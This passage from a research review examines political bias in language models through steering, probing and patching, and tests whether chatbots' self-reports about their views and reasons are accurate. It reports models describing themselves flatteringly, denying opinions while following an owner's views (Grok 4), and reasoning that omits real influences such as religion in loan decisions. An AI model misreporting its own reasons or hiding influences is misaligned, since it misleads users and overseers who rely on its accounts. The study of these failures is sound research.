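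It is also unclear how far the model leaned left in the first place. With the direction removed, it wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument. It called adding seats to the Supreme Court "a disaster for American democracy", an objection that Republicans have made more often than Democrats. The examples do not include answers without any intervention, so a reader cannot tell whether removing the direction introduced these leanings or left them in place.

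Both papers use the Medicare prompt, and in *The Neutral Mask* the unaltered assistant gave a neutral definition of the policy. The papers may have presented the prompt differently, but the comparison suggests that removing the direction could make an answer more slanted. Anyone who uses removal to measure a stance needs the unaltered answers as a baseline.

### Other languages and finer distinctions

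In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a political direction found in English also works in other languages. They calculated the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for liberal and conservative English texts, then used it to steer the model's answers to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. In English, the answers shifted as intended for all 11 wordings of the request. The same direction also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

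Outside English, steering often damaged the answers. Medium-strength steering toward liberal answers raised the average number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half of the test. In Romanian, conservative steering of the same strength raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. Some of the apparent political shift may therefore come from which questions the model still answered. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* that models encode political positions differently in different languages, and that researchers should align the directions before steering. Both studies made the model choose between agreeing and disagreeing, so they tell us little about how steering would affect an open-ended description of a politician.

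A single left–right direction can also mix up separate subjects. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for state authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. The separate probes also classified statements from new sources more accurately than a single left–right probe. If a senator wants higher taxes on the rich and stricter policing, a single party score could hide both positions.

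Hu and colleagues also found that a model's later layers can override political steering. They steered Mistral 7B to the right and asked about the social impact of raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor. In the middle layers, the most likely next word became "negative", but in the last two layers it changed to the beginning of "subjective", which would lead to an answer that avoids taking a position. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the model's internal intention and its output. Because the researchers had introduced the negative judgement themselves, the result shows that a neutral answer can hide a partisan signal, but not that the model had one of its own.

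### Evidence that would show a stance

A probe for stance would have to predict favourability instead of party. Researchers could measure the name effect for several hundred politicians, record the model's activations as it processes each name, and train a probe to predict the effect for some of them. The probe would have to predict the effect for the other politicians, in articles not used in training. It should also predict the effect better than party, fame and public approval alone, since otherwise it might only be detecting those.

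Even accurate predictions would not be enough, because a model can encode a reputation without endorsing it. For example, it has to represent that a senator is unpopular to answer a question about polls. Removing the direction would help to distinguish encoding from endorsement. Suppose Judith Crane's name lowers the favourability of summaries by 0.5, but by only 0.1 once the direction is removed. If the model can still identify her party and report her poll ratings, the direction is probably responsible for most of the name's effect and is more than a record of her reputation. The lower scores could still reflect accurate knowledge of what she has done, so the test would also need to include the fictional senator with Crane's record.

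*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is a template for such a study. It trained probes on the choices that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B made between pairs of tasks. To count as an evaluation, a direction in the model's activations had to predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, respond when the model's evaluation of a task changed, and alter its choices when the researchers steered along it. The study also checked how well a separate program could predict the preferences from the task text alone.

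Activation patching, another useful method, copies activations from one run of a model into another. An investigator could copy the activations from a summary that names Crane into a run with her name masked, and see whether the favourability falls. Unlike a large push, patching uses activations that really occurred. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) used patching to try to restore models' original stances after their prompts were reworded. Copying a layer's complete output at the answer position worked most reliably. In larger models, copying only part of a layer mainly moved the answer towards neutrality, so a patch could make a description of Crane milder without isolating the source of the harshness.

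As of December 2026, no published study appears to have predicted the name effect for politicians from a model's activations, or tested whether removing a favourability direction reduces the effect. Existing probes identify parties, ideologies and viewpoints, but none measures whether a model favours a particular senator.

Most of this work also uses small models that are now old. Kozlowski and colleagues found similar changes under political roles in eight models with up to 70 billion parameters, so at least that result is not specific to Llama 3.1 8B. Tam warns that other companies' post-training may connect partisan information to the output differently. Outside researchers cannot check this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because they have no access to the activations, but the companies could run the same tests.

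## Whether the model can say where its description came from

Any user can ask a chatbot why it called a senator evasive, even without access to its activations, and it will usually give a fluent answer. This answer is a self-report, a model's statement about its own views, behaviour or reasons. Researchers have compared several kinds of self-report with what models do. Many were inaccurate, and others were no better than what an outsider could have worked out.

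### Three claims a chatbot might make

Suppose a user objects to the word "evasive" in the profile of Ellen Marlow. The chatbot could justify the word in three ways, and each requires a different test.

| Self-report | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no political views" | The model has no stance on any politician or party | Score descriptions of many politicians, across wordings and readers |
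| "I would treat both parties alike" | Changing only a politician's party leaves the favourability score the same on average | Swap the names or parties of matched politicians |
| "That judgement came from the article" | The model would not have written it without the article | Remove the passage and repeat the request |

The claims are largely independent. A judge with political views can still treat both parties alike in court, and a model with a strong political lean can still copy a quotation from an article. The claim that the model has no views is the hardest to establish, because one stable lean on any topic would refute it.

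Post-training can teach a model to deny having political views whether or not it has any. A developer might write a few hundred example conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's politics and it replies that, as an AI, it has none. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to give that reply to similar questions, and human raters who prefer the modest answer make it more likely still. Neither step depends on how the model describes senators. A model that had absorbed a dislike of one party would learn the reply as easily as an even-handed model would, so the reply does not help a user tell them apart. Grok 4, for example, wrote that it had no personal opinions, then looked up Elon Musk's opinions and answered "Israel".

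### Predicting its own behaviour

A model's promise of equal treatment is a prediction about its own behaviour, so researchers can score it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their behaviour on nine evaluations covering demographic bias, sycophancy, capability, exploiting flaws in a scoring rule, misuse, lying under pressure, and misconduct by AI agents. Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

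In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user pushed back. The model had to predict this rate for each exam subject. The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which shows whether a model can at least tell where it behaves worse. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
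|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

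The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself worked about as well as asking it about AI agents in general. Each model's answers matched its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they matched the other models' behaviour (0.25). The researchers detected no improvement in the frontier models' self-reports, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

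Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training does not reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. They also think a model may not represent in any single computation how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. A model could therefore describe one senator after another without computing how it treats their parties on average. When they trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved somewhat, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before it.

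None of the nine evaluations tests political slant, so applying the result to politics means assuming that it holds there too, which is reasonable. Grok and GPT have leaned in opposite directions on several tests, so a model that used a general picture of chatbots to predict their slant would be wrong about at least one of them, possibly itself.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. In one case they asked whether models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. They then had the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, and again for an engineer. If a model favours a principle in a share *q* of its general answers and follows it in a share *c* of its specific choices, the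 deviation is

*D* = |*c* − *q*|

The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some of these deviations are not contradictions. Another general question was whether people value looks over financial success when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model had to imagine being a man called Peter and choose between two women. Answering that most people care more about looks is consistent with giving Peter different tastes.

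Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used more closely matched measures of self-description and behavior. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, then compared 25 models' ratings of the statements with their advice on the dilemmas. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas that divided human raters, so an obviously right answer is unlikely to explain the mismatch. But the models had to recommend one option, and a cautious adviser might have recommended neither.

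In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), eight small models wrote Democratic and Republican articles on 1,000 political topics. Each model then saw its own articles without labels and chose the one it preferred. All eight chose the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for a Cohere model to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. When asked which article was least biased, the Cohere model mostly chose the same articles as before, while Qwen's and Mistral's choices changed more.

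The study calls this self-assessment, but choosing an article reveals a preference without describing it. The choice may also depend on quality, if a model writes better Democratic articles than Republican ones. A direct test of political self-knowledge would be to ask each model beforehand to predict how often it would choose the Democratic article. If Phi-4 predicted 50%, it would be 26 points off.

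### Whether a model knows it followed the article

The claim that a judgement in the profile came from the article is a claim about what caused the chatbot to write it. The chatbot can point to the challenger's quotation, but anyone who reads the article and the profile could do the same, and the quotation may match the judgement without having caused it.

The chatbot's answer would be better evidence if the chatbot had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an otherwise equally informed outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires such access in its definition of introspection. A process counts only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, someone wakes up, looks at a thermometer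 reading taken during sleep and correctly reports a fever. The report isn't introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. Each of four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They seem to have inferred the temperature from the sentence, as an outsider would.

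Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question about the article in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B statements that contradicted the models' background knowledge. In one prompt, they attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica the claim that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, a car made by Nissan, and then asked who manufactured it. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

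To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, the researchers recorded the model's activations throughout its reasoning. They inserted each set of activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, they counted that set as containing "Nissan". An answer's belief dominance is the share of sets that contain it.

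This measure tracked the conflict between the prompt and background knowledge. The false answer was more dominant when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopaedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers strengthened the losing answer inside the model, the final choice shifted in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task.

The researchers then tested whether models could report belief dominance. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high groups, labelled 1, 2 and 3. A model saw 30 questions with their labels and had to label new ones. The instructions called the label a "brain activation" score without explaining it, so no model had to say in plain words whether it had relied on the prompt or its memory. On factual questions, the models chose the right label 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On a second task,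 about what a pronoun referred to, Gemma did somewhat better than chance and Llama did only slightly better.

In a further test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the question unchanged but injected activations for the false answer. Gemma then labelled that answer's dominance "high" on 47% of questions, up from 17%. They see this as evidence that the model was monitoring its own state.

Singh and colleagues replied that the labels can be predicted from the input alone. They trained simple classifiers on the model's representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed any context. The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they could not detect a conflict.

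| Label to predict | The model itself | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, dominance of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, dominance of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, dominance of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, dominance of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage, because they could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had 30. But the objection doesn't depend on the classifiers doing better, because a model can succeed without monitoring its own state if two names contain enough information to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up how often a name appears in text, which is related to how well a model remembers facts and how easily a prompt changes its answers. They add that injecting activations for the false answer could also disturb whatever the model computes from the names,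 so Gemma's changed labels do not prove self-monitoring either.

The same shortcut would work for politicians. A model could claim to have used the article for every little-known state legislator and its background knowledge for every president. It would often be right, but a person who knew nothing about its activations could guess the same answers. Better tests use exceptions to this pattern, such as a case where the model copied the wrong date of birth for a famous senator from the article.

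Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models of up to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during conversations, and compared the ratings with probe readings of the same states. The ratings were only weakly related to readings taken before the question, and more strongly related to those taken after it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the readings just as much. The study did not cover political evaluations, but if these behave similarly, a model that rates its attitude to Marlow after writing her profile may be describing a state that the question helped to create.

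### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments have had more positive results. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. After training on the prediction task, models did predict themselves better. The advantage held for simple tasks, but Binder and colleagues could not show it for more complex or unfamiliar ones.

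A model could pass this test by simulating its answer. To predict whether its profile of Marlow will contain "evasive", it could draft the profile internally and look for the word. The prediction would be useful to an investigator, but it would not explain why the word was there. The comparison also depends on how well the second model has learned to imitate the first. The training may have mattered too, since *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models without such training and found no sign of introspection about grammar.

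In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the highest weighted total. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

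In new conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character. The correlation between these reports and the weights that explained their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

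This is the best evidence that a model can describe what drives its decisions without seeing them. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained, and the reports may come from stored knowledge. While learning Macbeth's choices, a model may have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and it could later recall this without observing its own decision. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models could describe tendencies they had learned in training, such as taking risks, but the same training may have taught the description along with the behaviour.

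A model can also learn to act on preferences well before it can report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models and tested them at several points during training. At an early checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already matched the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose well but not to report accurately.

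Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Such an internal check might eventually show when to trust a self-report, at least for developers with access to the weights, but so far it works in a narrow setting with invented characters. An investigator could adapt the design to politics by training a model to describe invented senators with randomly assigned degrees of warmth, then asking it how warmly it describes each one.

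Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then on some trials added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations. The models sometimes reported the injection and seldom reported one that had not happened. Nothing in the text revealed the injections, so passing this test requires privileged access.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only have detected that something was unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt said that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection on these trials too. They failed to tell the two apart even when they could choose a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might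 do better. But if a model cannot distinguish the effect of its prompt from a change inside it, its answer is weak evidence of whether "evasive" came from the article or from training.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may leave out some of what shapes the answer. It still looks more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because it comes first and can affect the answer.

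Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that seven models left out of their reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed between versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a consideration, even counting those that said it was *not* a factor. In one pair, the reasoning described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected version, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one.

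The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions, but some of the others may have changed by chance, and the reasoning was then right not to mention religion. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 decisions changed in favour of the minority religion and 107 changed the other way. The difference is 93, or 3.7% of 2,500, and chance could explain the remaining 214. About 38 of the 307 changed decisions would have reasoning that cites religion. Even if all 38 were among the 93 that religion caused, the reasoning would have omitted religion from the other 55, which is more than half.

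In hiring decisions, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 to 5 points, also mostly without citing the trait. Other models did cite gender or race, so the omissions depend on the model and the trait. The study did not cover descriptions of politicians, but an investigator could apply the same design to them by changing only a senator's party in an article and checking whether the model's reasoning cites the party when the summary becomes harsher.

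In its reasoning, a model can also cite a rule that did not decide the outcome. In the Oversight Board's test, for example, models refused to criticise one leader under a general policy that they ignored for others. Sometimes the reasoning does reveal an influence, as with Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. An influence that appears in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but a senator's party may have affected the description even if the reasoning never mentions it.

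### What asking is good for

A model's unsupported claim to be even-handed is weak evidence because slanted models make it too. Suppose 98% of even-handed models and 95% of slanted ones make this claim. Someone who started with 50% odds that a model was even-handed would, after hearing the claim, raise that estimate only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%.

A model's admission of bias may not be much more reliable. If the user asks "Didn't you write that because you dislike her party?", a model that tends to agree with its users may say yes. An open question about what could have led to the word "evasive" avoids suggesting an answer. When direct measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking how AI agents in general would behave, because models describe themselves flatteringly. The user could ask the model, or a different chatbot, what in the three articles might lead an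 AI system to call Marlow evasive in a profile.

Asking a chatbot where its description came from is most useful when the answer names something a person can check. If the chatbot cites the challenger's quotation, the user can open the first article and see that the profile presented a rival's accusation as fact. That is worth knowing even if the quotation did not cause the chatbot to write the sentence.

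An investigator can also test the chatbot's explanation. If the chatbot attributes "evasive" to the columnist's tone, the investigator can remove the column and request the profile another hundred times. If the word appears in 80% of profiles written with the column and 20% of those written without it, the explanation was largely right, whether the model had privileged access or made a good guess. If the word still appears in 78% without the column, the column made little difference, and the investigator can next remove the challenger's quotation, first alone and then together with the column.
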